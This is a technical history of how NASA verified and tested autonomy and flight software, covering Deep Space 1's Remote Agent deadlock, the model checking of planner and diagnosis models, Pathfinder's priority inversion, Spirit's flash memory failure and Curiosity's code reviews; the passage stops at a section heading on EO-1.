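Nobody had simulated the next failure. As the agent began to start the ion engine, a message confirming one of the preparatory steps was lost between the flight software and the agent. The engine had behaved correctly, but without the message the agent's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched the real state, so the executive stopped the start-up sequence. Nayak and colleagues call that response correct, and it was, given the information the agent had. Rayman reported two days later that thrusting was the only planned activity the run had left out, and that the objectives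 did not require it because the agent had already operated the engine on Monday and Tuesday. The claim that the experiment achieved 100% of its objectives is therefore true of the formal list, but it does not mean that both runs went as planned.

The lost message went uncaught for a different reason than the deadlock. Bernard and colleagues write that the team knew the agent was vulnerable to message loss. Resending each reading periodically would have protected it, but the team had ruled this out of scope for an experiment. Model checking the agent's code would have helped only if the verification model allowed messages to be lost, and even then it would have found a vulnerability the team already knew about. In February 2000, Bernard and colleagues still could not explain why the message was lost.

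The reports written in 1999 agree that controllers stopped Tuesday's run and never sent the patch to the spacecraft. Popular accounts differ. *Very Remote Debugging* says the team diagnosed and fixed the running code on the spacecraft. Garret remembers that the engineers freed the stuck task by sending it an event, after which the scenario continued. This would probably have worked, since a single signal of event 1 would have woken task A, which would then have woken task B.

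### The command that could switch it off

Managers could accept flying software with a known deadlock partly because a single command, sent by the ground or by the spacecraft's own fault protection, could remove it from control. The RAX manager, a small program in the ordinary flight software, carried all messages between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft. On a shutdown, it cut off communication before stopping the agent's LISP program, so a malfunctioning agent could not keep issuing commands in the meantime. The shutdown did not depend on the agent working properly. Nayak and colleagues say this was an important factor in convincing the project that controllers could easily take back the spacecraft.

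The team also had Remote Agent react to faults at slightly lower thresholds than the fault protection did, so that Remote Agent could try a repair first. If it took too long, the fault protection would shut it down and deal with the fault itself.

That left two ways for the agent to endanger the spacecraft. It could use up memory, processor time or radio bandwidth, or it could issue a harmful command before anyone stopped it. The team tested the risk to resources by having the agent run a script written to use them up. To catch harmful commands, engineers responsible for each subsystem reviewed the commands from normal runs, and an automatic checker compared them with the flight rules.

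A switch like this is useful only if something prompts its use. The deadlock produced no dangerous reading that could have triggered the fault protection. The agent's components sent regular signals that they were still running, but a program can run without making progress. People caught the failure because they knew the engine should have stopped.

### A weekend in the clean room

Havelund's group at Ames heard about the failure on Tuesday and offered to help. On Friday morning the Remote Agent team gave the group the executive's source code, without revealing where the error was, and challenged them to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The group gave themselves the weekend, to finish before their colleagues returned from JPL on Monday and could influence the result. They called this a "clean room" experiment.

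The researchers split into two teams. On Friday afternoon, the first team read through the code and picked out about 700 questionable lines, without being certain that they contained the error. On Saturday afternoon, it gave the lines to the second team and explained the data structures, but didn't hint at what it suspected. The second team spent most of its time understanding the code. By Sunday morning it had a small model in Java, and the model checker found the same deadlock that had occurred in flight five days earlier.

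The tool was Java PathFinder, a translator from Java to Promela that the group had begun after the laborious hand translation of 1997. It was 6,000 lines of LISP and had taken eight months to write. The group had already used it on a 1,500-line game server and on communication protocols for satellites and for the space shuttle's ground control. But the executive was written in LISP, so the researchers still had to translate it by hand, this time into Java.

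Their model contained little more than two tasks and the events they exchanged. In the real program the event counters could rise indefinitely, so the model checker would never have run out of new states. The researchers therefore made each counter return to zero after two. They had not proved that this was safe, and three signals in quick succession would make a counter look unchanged. The group later repeated the exercise with a new tool that simplified the program automatically. It replaced the counters with yes-or-no facts about them, such as whether the remembered count equals the current one. When the tool could not work out the new value of such a fact, the model checker tried both. The simplified program was therefore guaranteed to allow everything the original could do, unlike the hand-made models of 1997.

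The weekend was a flawed test of whether model checking would have caught the error before flight. Members of both teams noticed by eye that the suspicious loop resembled the daemon error, and Havelund and colleagues say this helped greatly to narrow down the work. The teams also knew that a serious error in the executive had stopped it, and roughly which kind of communication was involved. Nobody checking the code in 1998 would have known any of that. The Ames group also did not try the method on the whole executive or on code that nobody suspected.

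The experiment is better evidence for a narrower claim, which Havelund and colleagues also make, that a model checker is good at answering "focused queries". The researchers suspected an error from reading the code, and the model checker found a specific sequence of steps that ended in deadlock. Reducing the suspect code to a model small enough to search took about two hours, compared with 12 person-weeks of modeling in 1997. The earlier study also helped, because it had taught the researchers what the mistake looked like. A reviewer with the same knowledge, reading the new code before launch, might have found the error without any tool.

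## What has formal analysis found in planners and diagnosis models?

Formal analysis has found errors in the domain models that planners and diagnosis systems reason from, but most of the reported errors were in small or experimental models. It found a few minor bugs in the diagnosis model that flew on Deep Space 1. A very large but incomplete search of the planner model that flew on the Earth Observing One satellite (EO-1) found none. Deep Space 1's planner had serious problems late in development, but in most of them the planner worked as designed and ran out of time, which checking a domain model can't reveal.

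### How a planner can fail

The deadlock on Deep Space 1 was an error in the executive's code, but a planner can fail even if its code has no errors. In *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) distinguish two kinds of failure. First, the planner may produce a plan that violates a mission requirement. If the engine enforces the domain model faithfully, the fault lies in the model, which permits something the mission forbids. Second, the planner may produce no plan within its time limit. The number of partial plans it may have to consider grows exponentially, so there will always be solvable problems that it can't solve in time.

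Bernard and colleagues count 233 problem reports about the planner, out of 580 for the whole Remote Agent project. They attribute about 45% of the 233 to the domain model and less than 10% to the engine. Smith and colleagues list 57 engine bugs among 193 planner bugs, or nearly 30%, so the two reports must differ in what they count as part of the engine.

A domain model is easier to translate for a model checker than a program is, because it is already a high-level description. Pecheur explains that engineers can often translate it without first simplifying it. Simplifying the executive by hand was one of the hard parts of the 1997 study. A domain model is still easy to get wrong, because its rules interact. A rule that is too weak permits improper plans, and one that is too strong may rule out every plan.

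### Two reasonable rules and a forbidden plan

An invented example shows how a weak rule escapes notice. A domain model has one timeline for the spacecraft's orientation and another for its camera, and an exposure takes three minutes. Two rules connect the timelines:

- An exposure may begin only while the spacecraft is pointing at the asteroid.
- The spacecraft must point at the asteroid for at least five minutes before it turns back to Earth.

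Turning during an exposure would smear the picture, so the mission requires

G ¬(exposing ∧ turning)

A model checker that explores every plan the rules permit will find this trace:

| Minute | Event | Orientation | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pointing begins | At asteroid | Idle |
| 4 | Exposure begins | At asteroid | Exposing |
| 5 | Turn begins | Turning | Exposing |

The plan satisfies both rules but still ruins the picture. Requiring the pointing period to contain the whole exposure fixes the error. Testing could easily miss it. If the planner normally schedules an exposure as soon as pointing begins, it will produce good plans until some other activity delays the camera.

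Many model checkers have no clocks and represent only the order of events. If an engineer instead repaired the model by requiring exposures to begin within the first minute of pointing, every exposure would end by minute 4, before any turn could start. A checker without clocks would still report the order "pointing, exposure, turn" as a violation, because it can't establish that the exposure ends before the turn starts.

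### Translating planner models

John Penix, Charles Pecheur and Klaus Havelund made the Ames group's first attempt to formally analyze a domain model in *Using Model Checking to Validate AI Planner Domain Models* (1998). They translated a small model of an autonomous robot by hand from the language of Remote Agent's planner into the languages of the model checkers Spin, SMV and Murphi. Such analysis can detect contradictions among the model's rules and check whether properties the designers take for granted actually follow from them. According to Pecheur, the analysis found several flaws that testing had missed.

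SMV took 0.05 seconds, while Spin and Murphi took about 30 seconds. The rules of a planner model constrain each step only weakly, so a great many states are possible at any moment. Spin and Murphi visit these states one by one, while SMV represents whole sets of them with logical formulas. But the translations ignored durations, and the robot model was small.

In *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund kept the durations. UPPAAL is a model checker for timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. Their algorithm turns each timeline into an automaton and each activity or condition on it into a state. A minimum duration becomes a condition for leaving the state, and a maximum duration becomes a limit on staying there. If a rule requires events on two timelines to coincide, the two automata must change state together.

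In one example, a rover waits at its spacecraft for up to 10 time units, then takes 5 to 20 to drive to a rock and 3 to 9 to pick it up. UPPAAL checks whether any run can reach the planner's goal, "the rock is with the rover". The trace it returns is itself a plan, with the same steps as the planner's.

The example also contains a dead end that Khatib and colleagues do not mention. After picking up the rock, the rover may drive off to fetch another, but the model has only one. In the printed automata, a pickup can finish only when the rock changes from "on the ground" to "with the rover", which can't happen twice. A deadlock check would show that the rover gets stuck in its second pickup, which it can't finish and can't continue past the 9-unit limit.

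Khatib and colleagues report no errors in Deep Space 1's own planner model. Their algorithm worked on models of limited size, and they judged complete planning models much too complex to translate, even though one of them, Muscettola, had helped develop the planner.

JPL tried to apply formal analysis at scale. *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* (Smith, Holzmann and colleagues, 2005) expressed a planner's domain model in Promela, the modeling language of the Spin model checker, and formally specified what a desirable plan must satisfy. *Automated Testing of Planning Models* (Havelund, Groce and colleagues, 2009) then automated the translation into Promela for ASPEN, the planner that ran on EO-1. The usual method had been to run ASPEN on various goals and inspect about 100 plans by eye. In the translation, each activity becomes a process with a beginning and an end, and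 Spin explores the possible orders of these events, ignoring duration.

They demonstrate the tool on a toy model that contains both kinds of mistake, in which a rover has to drill a hole and then transmit the results. When they asked Spin for a run that ended in a transmission, it produced one in which the rover transmitted before drilling, because no rule required the data buffer to be full. After they added that rule, Spin found no plan at all. Drilling and transmitting need 100 units of power, but the rover can use only 90. The battery starts with 75 units and gains 25 from a recharge, and another rule keeps it from falling below 10.

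EO-1's real model had more than 100 activities in about 7,300 lines, from which the tool generated about 4,000 lines of Promela. The satellite's two imaging instruments share a data recorder, and the model's designers worried that one activity might read from the recorder while another was writing to it. In its larger run, Spin explored 2.5 billion states in 2.6 days on one processor, or eight hours on eight processors, and found no conflict. Ignoring durations could not have hidden a conflict, because it only adds possible orders of events.

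The search was still incomplete. To save memory, Spin used bit-state hashing, which records only a few bits for each visited state. If a new state has the same bits as an old one, Spin skips it and may miss whatever follows from it. Havelund and colleagues claim to verify "with high probability" that unsafe plans are absent, but give no figure for that probability or for the share of states that Spin covered. The result also covers only one property, and operators encountered other errors in EO-1's models during flight.

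### Diagnosis models

Livingstone, Remote Agent's diagnosis system, uses a model in which each component has a set of modes, such as open, closed or stuck for a valve. Each mode has conditions that determine the next mode, and exactly one of those conditions should hold at every step. Suppose a closed valve opens when it receives a command, but stays closed when the pressure is low. If the command arrives at low pressure, both conditions hold, and the model requires the valve to be open and closed at once. If no condition holds, the model leaves the next mode undetermined.

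*Towards Automatic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Simmons, Pecheur and Srinivasan, 2000) describes a program that translates Livingstone models into SMV. The program automatically generates three properties to check: the conditions never overlap, they leave no gaps, and every mode is reachable. Engineers can add others, for example that the temperature reads high whenever the heater is on.

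Deep Space 1's diagnosis model was several thousand lines long and had already been tested extensively, but the translator still helped identify several bugs, all minor. Simmons and colleagues found several significant bugs in models that had not had such testing, which described the driving systems of two mobile robots. These bugs included contradictory conditions and modes that no sequence of events could reach. The difference suggests that testing had already removed most of the serious errors of this kind from the flight model. Bernard and colleagues also call the diagnosis system the most stable part of Remote Agent.

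Engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used the translator while building a model of a plant that would make rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere. They could state properties in the language they already knew, without writing SMV code. The model had about 10⁵⁰ states, and SMV processed it in under a minute, partly because every state was within three steps of the start. A program in which errors appear only after a long sequence of steps would be much harder to check.

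A correct model does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. Pecheur pointed out that the spacecraft may not have enough sensors to tell one fault from another, or that the diagnosis engine may miss the right answer because it takes shortcuts. He therefore proposed running the real engine while a test driver systematically steers it through different faults and schedules.

Mahtab (2004), in *Automated Verification of Model-based Programs Under Uncertainty*, did something similar at MIT for Titan, an executive that also diagnoses faults from a model. To save time, Titan considers only some of the possible explanations for what it observes. This behavior is hard to describe formally, and any description would go out of date whenever programmers changed Titan's approximations. Mahtab's tool runs Titan itself and lists the most likely sequences of events in which the spacecraft misses its goal, for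 example because an engine fails while heating up. It doesn't search for unlikely failures, so it can't show that the program is correct.

### Checking finished plans and the executive that runs them

It is much easier to check one finished plan than to check every plan a domain model permits. Smith and colleagues built an oracle for Deep Space 1's planner, a program that decides whether the output of a test is correct. It loaded each plan into a database and compared it with requirements written in logic. The planner's own rules had the form

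A → B ∧ R(A, B)

which means that if activity A is in the plan, then activity B is too, and the two stand in the time relation R. For the camera example, the requirement would be that every exposure lies within a period of pointing at the asteroid. The oracle would reject the forbidden plan, provided that some test had led the planner to produce it.

The oracle checked each plan against two sets of requirements. The team generated the first set automatically from the domain model, so a violation meant that the engine had failed to enforce its own rules. The team wrote the second set separately, and spacecraft engineers reviewed it in English. A plan that satisfied the domain model but broke one of these requirements revealed an error in the model. The method depends on the second set being complete and correctly translated into logic. People still had to find the cause of each test failure,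 which took eight to ten workdays in a typical test cycle.

Another group at JPL checked logs from tests of the whole Remote Agent. It put the messages from about 60 runs into a database and wrote the flight rules, the mission's restrictions on commanding the spacecraft, as queries. Each query took about two minutes, and every run obeyed every rule. According to Pecheur, this was much faster to set up than a typical model-checking task, but the result covers only those runs.

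A correct plan can still fail if the executive carries it out incorrectly. In *Experiment on Verification of a Planetary Rover Controller*, Akhavan, Bensalem and colleagues looked for such errors in the executive of K9, an experimental rover at NASA Ames. NASA researchers also used this executive, about 8,000 lines of Java, to compare verification methods. K9's plans specify time limits for each action and whether to continue if it fails. Akhavan and colleagues wrote a program that turns a plan into timed automata that accept all its correct executions. They inverted these to get an observer that accepts only the incorrect ones, then ran it alongside a model of the executive. Any execution that both accepted would be an error.

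The analysis found no errors in four plans, each with three to six nodes. The automata for one six-node plan had 164,391 states, while those for another plan with the same structure but different time limits had 1,617. Time limits can evidently affect the number of states more than the length of the plan does.

This is weak evidence that the real executive was correct. Akhavan and colleagues extracted the model from the Java code by hand and acknowledge that it may differ from the code. They also left out the rover's database and the component that checks conditions, assuming that both worked. Engineers can also use the observers without the model, to check recorded runs of the real program.

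### What testing found late in Deep Space 1's planner

The planner's testers described its input by 20 parameters, including the start time, the state of the camera and the duration of turns. They could not try every combination, so they generated tests in which every pair of chosen values occurred together at least once. In a second set of tests, they changed one parameter at a time from a case known to work, which made failures easier to explain. Running and analyzing both sets, along with some interface tests, took almost six work-weeks for each release. The tests found 88% of the known bugs that led to incorrect plans or to no plan in time, but only half of the known bugs in the interfaces and the engine.

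Many new problems appeared in the last four months of the project, after the formal tests had ended. In the vast majority, the planner backtracked until it ran out of time. Bernard and colleagues attribute this partly to the mistaken assumption that no turn would take more than 20 minutes.

In March 1999 the team also replaced the six-day scenario with a two-day one to meet new restrictions from the project. This removed gaps between activities that the planner could have used to fit things in without backtracking. Smith and colleagues write in one place that the new goals exposed no new bugs and in another that the change caused new failures to find a plan. The account by Bernard and colleagues supports the second statement.

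Testing by pairs was another cause. One failure depended on three quantities at once: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next opportunity to take navigation pictures, and the duration of the turn to the first asteroid. The following invented tests show how such a failure can slip through. Each quantity has two possible values, and the four tests cover every pair:

| Engine start-up | Turn | Next picture opportunity |
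|---|---|---|
| Quick | Short | Far off |
| Quick | Long | Soon |
| Slow | Short | Soon |
| Slow | Long | Far off |

The hardest case, a slow start-up and a long turn with little time before the opportunity, is missing. The team found the real failure by chance while integrating the software.

By then it was too late to repeat the full range of tests for the new scenario. The team designed the two-day scenario to avoid the harmful combinations and concentrated on one variable, when a fault might force the planner to start again. Starting one second later usually produces the same plan with slightly different times. The plan's structure changes only at certain moments, such as when it becomes too late to use a picture opportunity. The team therefore used 88 tests at, near and between 25 such boundaries to represent all 172,800 possible start times.

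The team inferred from 88 tests that the planner would find no plan for about 0.5% of the possible start times, or about 14 minutes in two days. This estimate would be wrong if the team had overlooked a boundary. The team accepted the risk and prepared contingency procedures. While waiting for a plan, the executive would hold the spacecraft in an idle state that it could stay in indefinitely without harm.

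### Which of these problems could a model checker have found?

That depends on whether a plan existed in the cases where the planner failed to find one.

If no plan existed, the rules and goals were too strict for that situation, and a timed model checker such as UPPAAL could in principle have shown this. UPPAAL works with whole ranges of time values, whereas the testers sampled only a few, so it could have covered every combination of start-up time, turn duration and picture opportunity, including the one that the pairwise tests missed. But Deep Space 1's planner model was too complex for the translation that Khatib and colleagues had developed.

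If a plan did exist, a model checker might have found it, which would have shown that the domain model was not at fault. But the model checker would not have predicted that the planner would run out of time, because that depends on the order in which the planner tries its options and on the speed of the processor, which are not part of the domain model. To predict that, engineers would have had to run the real planner on many inputs, as the 88 tests did, or build a verification model of its search, which Pecheur expected to be laborious and error-prone. Bernard and colleagues describe the late failures as thrashing by a planner that was otherwise operating correctly, so in most of them a plan probably existed and the planner ran out of time before finding it. They do not say whether plans existed for the remaining 0.5% of start times.

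A verification model could have exposed the mistake about turns if an engineer had left turn duration unlimited instead of copying the 20-minute limit. The checker would then have found that some situations with very long turns have no plan, and someone would have had to ask how long turns really take.

Recent work makes it easier to trust a finding that no plan exists. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, translate a planning problem into timed automata and run an efficient model checker on them. A separate program then checks the result and certifies that the problem has no solution. Wang and Abdulaziz verified their implementation of the translation in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, and the certificate checker has also been formally proved correct, so a mistake in the translation could not lead to a false certificate.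 With such a certificate, the Deep Space 1 team would have known whether to relax the rules and goals or to improve the planner's search.

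## What did it find, and what got past it, on Cassini and the Mars rovers?

A planner and an executive depend on ordinary flight software to store their files, pass their messages and restart the computer after a fault. Engineers model-checked parts of that software on Cassini, the Mars Exploration Rovers and Curiosity, and found errors in requirements and in concurrent code. Two well-known failures on Mars, on Pathfinder in 1997 and the rover Spirit in 2004, began in commercial library code that the teams did not fully understand, and there is no sign that anyone had formally analyzed that code.

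### Cassini's requirements

Schneider, Easterbrook and colleagues used Spin to check a Cassini controller that had to keep working after a fault. They simplified the model enough to search it exhaustively, then tested whether the design met the controller's critical functional requirements. They found an error in the detailed requirements and two requirements that were missing or ambiguous.

None of the three was a coding error. Model checking helped here with validation, probably because an engineer who builds a model has to decide what the controller does in each situation, and an ambiguous requirement leaves that open. Schneider and colleagues add that the method works on a partial specification, so a project can use it while the specification and the program are both still changing. *Experiences Using Formal Methods for Requirements Modeling*, by Easterbrook, Lutz and colleagues, describes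 three case studies that started even earlier. The case studies applied formal methods to spacecraft fault-protection requirements that were still evolving, and the researchers fed the results back to the projects.

### Pathfinder's missed deadline

After Mars Pathfinder landed in July 1997, its computer began to reset itself from time to time. Glenn Reeves, who led the spacecraft's software team, explains why in *What really happened on Mars?* (1997).

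One processor ran all the tasks, and the commercial operating system, VxWorks, gave it to whichever ready task had the highest priority. The computer exchanged data with the spacecraft's devices eight times a second. A scheduling task, which had the highest priority of the tasks involved, prepared each exchange. A high-priority distribution task passed on the data from the previous exchange. A low-priority weather task handled readings from the meteorological instrument, which it received through a message channel that came with VxWorks and had an internal lock.

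The failure took four steps:

1. The weather task takes the lock. Before it can release the lock, several medium-priority tasks become ready and the operating system switches to them.
2. The distribution task wakes and takes over the processor. It tries to send new weather data, but the lock is taken, so it has to wait.
3. The medium-priority tasks resume. While they are running, the weather task can't run, so it can't release the lock.
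4. The scheduling task wakes for the next exchange and finds that the distribution task has not finished. It declares an error, and the computer resets.

Engineers call this priority inversion, because tasks of medium priority hold up one of high priority. The usual remedy is priority inheritance, which temporarily gives a task holding a lock the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. In step 3, the weather task would then have run first and released the lock. VxWorks offered priority inheritance but left it off by default for this channel. The team switched it on after testing the effect on every other part of the software that used the same setting.

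Accounts differ on why it was off. Lowry, in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, writes that an engineer left it out deliberately to save processor time. Reeves denies that his team consciously decided this, saying "We just missed it." He writes that the vendor, Wind River, had left the option off for performance, so Lowry may be describing the vendor's decision. The team had protected several other locks in its software against priority inversion, so it evidently knew the danger but overlooked a lock inside a library it hadn't written.

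Black-box testing, which looks only at a program's inputs and outputs, might have found the error, although Lowry also reports a judgment that it could not have. The team saw the problem before landing, failed to reproduce it and gave it a lower priority than the landing software. After the failure on Mars, the team repeated the same activities in the laboratory and got the reset in less than 18 hours. Earlier tests had stopped at what the team considered the best possible data rates, but the real rates were higher and kept the medium-priority tasks busier. Explaining the reset was harder, and required a facility the team had built into the software to record what the tasks and the operating system were doing.

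Reeves attributes the missed error to limited testing and lack of time, and does not mention formal analysis. The error therefore belongs with those in code that nobody analyzed, like the deadlock on Deep Space 1. But a routine search for deadlocks would not have found it, because no task waits forever. The weather task eventually runs and releases the lock, but too late. To catch the error, an engineer would have had to specify that the distribution task must finish before the scheduling task next wakes. The verification model would also have needed the priorities, some account of how long each task runs, and the lock inside the library, which an engineer who didn't know about it would have left out.

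### Spirit's reboot loop

Before landing in January 2004, the Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, each had to carry a much larger store of files than Pathfinder's weather messages required. A commercial library managed the files.

The store was 224 megabytes of flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. JPL engineers had used Spin on key parts of the rovers' control software. In a later summary of their work on the rovers and other missions, they reported that almost all of these efforts found unsuspected defects, especially in concurrency. The summary doesn't show how serious the defects in the rovers' code were.

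The file library was apparently not among the parts they checked. Reeves and Neilson write in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly* that no developer was assigned to investigate or review it. In the computer's working memory, the library kept a map of all files. When the rover deleted a file, the library marked its entry as deleted but kept it in the map. New files could reuse these entries, so the map's size depended on the largest number of files each directory had ever held. A directory that had shrunk from 1,000 files to ten would still take up 1,000 entries.

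Two wrong settings made this dangerous. One let the library take memory without limit from a pool that the whole system shared. The other made the memory software suspend any task that requested memory after the pool ran out, when it should have reported an error to the task.

On 21 January 2004, Spirit's 18th Martian day, or sol, the rover was testing the motor of an instrument's mirror. The failure then unfolded as follows:

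1. The test creates many new files. The library asks for more memory, but none is left.
2. The memory software suspends the task that is creating the files.
3. A monitoring program detects the suspended task and resets the computer.
4. As the computer restarts, the library rebuilds its map from the flash memory, deleted files included, and uses up the memory again.
5. The next attempt to create a file leads back to step 2.

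The suspended task still held the lock on the file systems, so every other task that needed them had to wait, including the one that shut the rover down for the night. Spirit therefore stayed on and drained its batteries until a hardware safeguard disconnected them. In 1997, Spin had found a similar error in Deep Space 1's executive, where a lock could remain in the table after its task had ended.

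The software left 15 minutes or an hour between resets so that controllers could intervene. On sol 21 they sent a command to start the computer without the flash memory. The hardware processed this command without help from the software. Controllers reformatted the flash memory on sol 32, and Spirit resumed its science the next day. Reeves and Neilson think the mission might well have been lost without the sol 21 command.

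The team came close to finding the problem before launch. Some developers knew that the library's memory could grow, and they planned to measure it during tests before settling the configuration. The schedule was tight, no test failed, and they never finished. Data from one rehearsal showed free memory shrinking, but nobody analyzed them until after the failure.

Spirit's failure also involved code that nobody had formally analyzed, but it stemmed from the team's false belief that only the total capacity of the flash memory limited its use. Reeves and Neilson call the library's treatment of deleted files a design flaw. Groce, Havelund and colleagues, in *Establishing Flight Software Reliability*, say that the failure was not strictly due to a bug, because the library and the flight software both behaved as described. If they are right, verifying the library against its description would have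 found nothing.

A hand-made verification model based on that belief would have freed the memory whenever the rover deleted a file, and it would have passed. A model checker that ran the library's real code could have caught the error if it had been given a property such as "deleting a file frees the memory that its entry used". Deleting a single file would have violated that property. Without it, the checker would have had to create enough files to exhaust several megabytes of memory, far more than an exhaustive search can usually handle.

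In April 2004 the project sent up new software that removed deleted entries at each start and limited how long a shutdown would wait for the file system. The update did not cap the library's memory, although Reeves and Neilson consider a cap the correct solution. A cap might have exposed new behavior when the memory ran out, and testing for this would have delayed the update on a rover with a limited life.

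### A file system that engineers could check

After Spirit, JPL's Laboratory for Reliable Software wrote its own flash file systems, which never request extra memory while running. Groce and colleagues describe how the laboratory tried to verify them, beginning with a proof. Three months of work with the theorem prover ACL2 produced over 230 theorems, but these established only that the design of one function, which creates a directory, was partially correct. They did not cover the C code.

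Automatic tools did little better. The engineers tried them on a 50-line function that removes superfluous slashes and dots from file paths. Two tools that derive a simplified model from source code produced neither a proof nor a counterexample. Another, CBMC, turns all runs up to a fixed length into one logical formula. It verified the function for paths of up to six characters, but for longer paths it had not finished after 24 hours or more.

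The engineers then had Spin run the C code itself. Spin picks an operation, such as creating or deleting a file, and calls the real function. The test program performs the same operation on a second file system and compares the results, including any error codes. When Spin reaches a state it has visited before, it restores the program's memory to an earlier state and tries another operation. It can also simulate a reset in the middle of an operation, after which the operation must either be complete or have had no effect.

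This method doesn't use a hand-made model of the file system, which could go out of date. It also doesn't need a full list of properties, because any disagreement between the two file systems points to an error in at least one of them. It would still miss an error that both share, so for Curiosity, the engineers compared the flash file system with one that a different developer had written independently, as well as with the rover's other file system.

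Spin also got much further with the path function once the engineers reduced the alphabet to the characters that the function treats specially and one ordinary letter. An alphabet of four characters, for instance, allows about 17 million possible paths of 12 characters, compared with about 8 × 10²⁸ for an alphabet of 256.

Automated testing, with and without Spin, found hundreds of errors in the file systems. Groce and colleagues believe that inspection and traditional testing would almost certainly have missed some of them. Random testing, which the engineers had meant as a stopgap, found dozens of subtle errors, including one that lost the record of damaged memory blocks after a complicated series of writes and reboots. Spin was more thorough in longer runs. In one comparison, using a simplified description of the flash memory, Spin reached every state the engineers knew to be reachable,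 while three hours of random testing reached no more than 65% of them.

Even so, Spin could not show that the file system was free of errors. Searches lasting a week indicated that even a very small flash memory had trillions of reachable states. To save effort, the engineers had Spin treat two states as the same if they matched on certain features, so its searches were incomplete, like the search of EO-1's planner model.

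Spin and random testing both missed an error in the file system's read and write operations because the engineers had tried only file positions and lengths that seemed reasonable. With extremely large values, the position and length added up to more than the computer could represent, so the sum wrapped around to a small number and passed the check against the file's size. Another tool, Splat, found the error by calculating inputs that would send the program down paths it had not yet taken.

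Over four months, the engineers discovered that changes to the test program had introduced faults that kept it from detecting basic file system errors. They noticed only because the developers' separate tests had found such errors. Groce and colleagues now recommend counting the distinct paths that the tests take through the code, since each faulty version they examined covered noticeably fewer paths than the standard one.

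### Curiosity before launch

Curiosity, which landed in August 2012, ran 120 parallel tasks, so its engineers had good reason to worry about race conditions. They used Spin on several critical components, including three that they named:

- the boot-control algorithm, which decides which of the rover's two computers takes control at start-up;
- the flash file system;
- the data-management subsystem, about 45,000 lines of C.

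They checked mainly for concurrency errors. They wrote a Spin model of the data-management subsystem by hand, in about 1,600 lines, working closely with its designer. They checked the file system after every change to its code, and were often surprised by how easily Spin found newly introduced errors.

For smaller pieces of concurrent code, they extracted the model automatically with a program called Modex. Gerard Holzmann, who created Spin, told Tech Briefs that this approach dates from the late 1990s, when he was helping to verify a telephone switch for Lucent. The engineer writes a short file listing the functions to extract and the tasks that call them. Modex then translates the C code statement by statement, keeping the order in which the program can execute them, and passes the result to Spin.

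NASA's rules prevented the engineers from publishing the rover's code, so they demonstrated Modex on a public algorithm for a queue that several tasks can use at once. The algorithm's inventors had published a four-page summary of a proof that it was correct. Later attempts to prove the algorithm correct with a theorem prover took several months and showed that both the proof and the algorithm were wrong. The engineers wrote a small test in which one task adds the numbers 0 to 9 to the queue and another checks that they come out in order. Modex and Spin found an error in 12 seconds. If the first task is interrupted just before it finishes adding 0, the second task can remove the 0 twice.

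It is harder to tell how much the same methods achieved on Curiosity. The engineers reported finding and removing "several vulnerabilities" before launch, but gave no exact number or description, so we can't judge whether any would have endangered the mission.

The published figures on code review are much fuller. Four static analyzers (Coverity, Codesonar, Semmle and Uno) checked the whole program every night, and their findings overlapped surprisingly little. Human reviewers' comments went on the same list as the tool reports, and the developer responsible for each module had to answer every item. In 145 reviews between 2008 and 2012, the project dealt with about 10,000 human comments and 30,000 tool reports. About 84% of these led to code changes, and the rates for human comments and tool reports differed by less than two percentage points. Developers rejected 12.3% of all items but were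 overruled in the final review in a third of those cases, or about 1,600 times.

These figures show that the developers took the reports seriously, but they don't measure how many failures the changes prevented. Many of the tools' checks looked for violations of the project's coding rules, which are not necessarily defects. The engineers also found that human reviewers excelled at finding design flaws, while the tools were more reliable at spotting common coding mistakes.

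### Did anything go wrong in the parts they had checked?

At least three later problems on Curiosity affected data storage or data management, the areas that two of the model-checked components served. Hardware was probably the main cause of two of these problems.

In February 2013, errors in the flash memory of Curiosity's main computer hung several tasks and kept the computer from shutting down to recharge the batteries, much as on Spirit. A timer should have forced a restart, but the software kept resetting the timer. Controllers switched to the backup computer within 16 hours. Investigators traced the errors to a single chip and concluded that mistakes in the flight software had made the fault worse. Those mistakes may have been in the file system or in the tasks that used it. The file-system tests had included simulated hardware faults, but whether the rover can still shut down when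 a task hangs depends on the whole system, not just the file system.

In September 2018, Curiosity's backup computer, by then in regular use, lost access to its stored data. The data structure of the storage area had become corrupted, according to *Curiosity Update, Sols 2163-2256* (Lakdawalla, 2018). Steven Lee, the deputy project manager, said in remarks published by Fox News that the cause could be either faulty memory or a software bug. Engineers later reformatted the computer to isolate areas of "bad" memory (JPL, 2019), which suggests a hardware fault.

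JPL's *New Curiosity 'Safe Mode' Status Expected to be Brief* (2013) reported that Curiosity put itself into standby in March 2013 after a command file failed a size check. Universe Today quotes JPL's explanation that a bug had appended an unrelated file to the one being checked. That could have happened in the file system or in the software that handled commands, so this problem is harder to trace to one component.

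The clearest case is Curiosity's reset on 7 November 2013, hours after engineers installed a new version of its flight software. In *Curiosity driving again after bungled software upgrade* (Clark, 2013), project manager Jim Erickson explains that the old version had deleted a piece of data but left its entry in the catalog of data to send to Earth. When the new version followed that entry, it found what looked like corrupted memory and triggered a reset. JPL's *Curiosity Out of Safe Mode* (2013) also attributes the faulty catalog to an error in the existing software. The team reproduced the problem on the ground the next day, and the rover was operating normally again by 10 November.

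Neither account names the module, but keeping track of data products is data management, so the error was probably in or near a component that engineers had model-checked before launch. They had looked mainly for concurrency errors. To catch this error, they would have needed to check that every catalog entry refers to data that still exist. Even that check could have missed it if they checked only the new version and started from an empty or correct catalog, because the faulty entry came from the old version.

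## Which in-flight failures came from wrong assumptions about the spacecraft or its surroundings?

The most detailed record of such failures comes from the EO-1 satellite. Its team described four anomalies from 2004 and 2005, each involving a wrong assumption about the satellite, its sensor readings or its operators. None endangered the satellite. Similar mistakes did far more harm to other missions. The DART spacecraft hit another satellite in 2005, the Japanese company ispace crashed its first lunar lander in 2023, and NASA lost its Lunar Trailblazer probe in 2025.

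### How the EO-1 team checked its software

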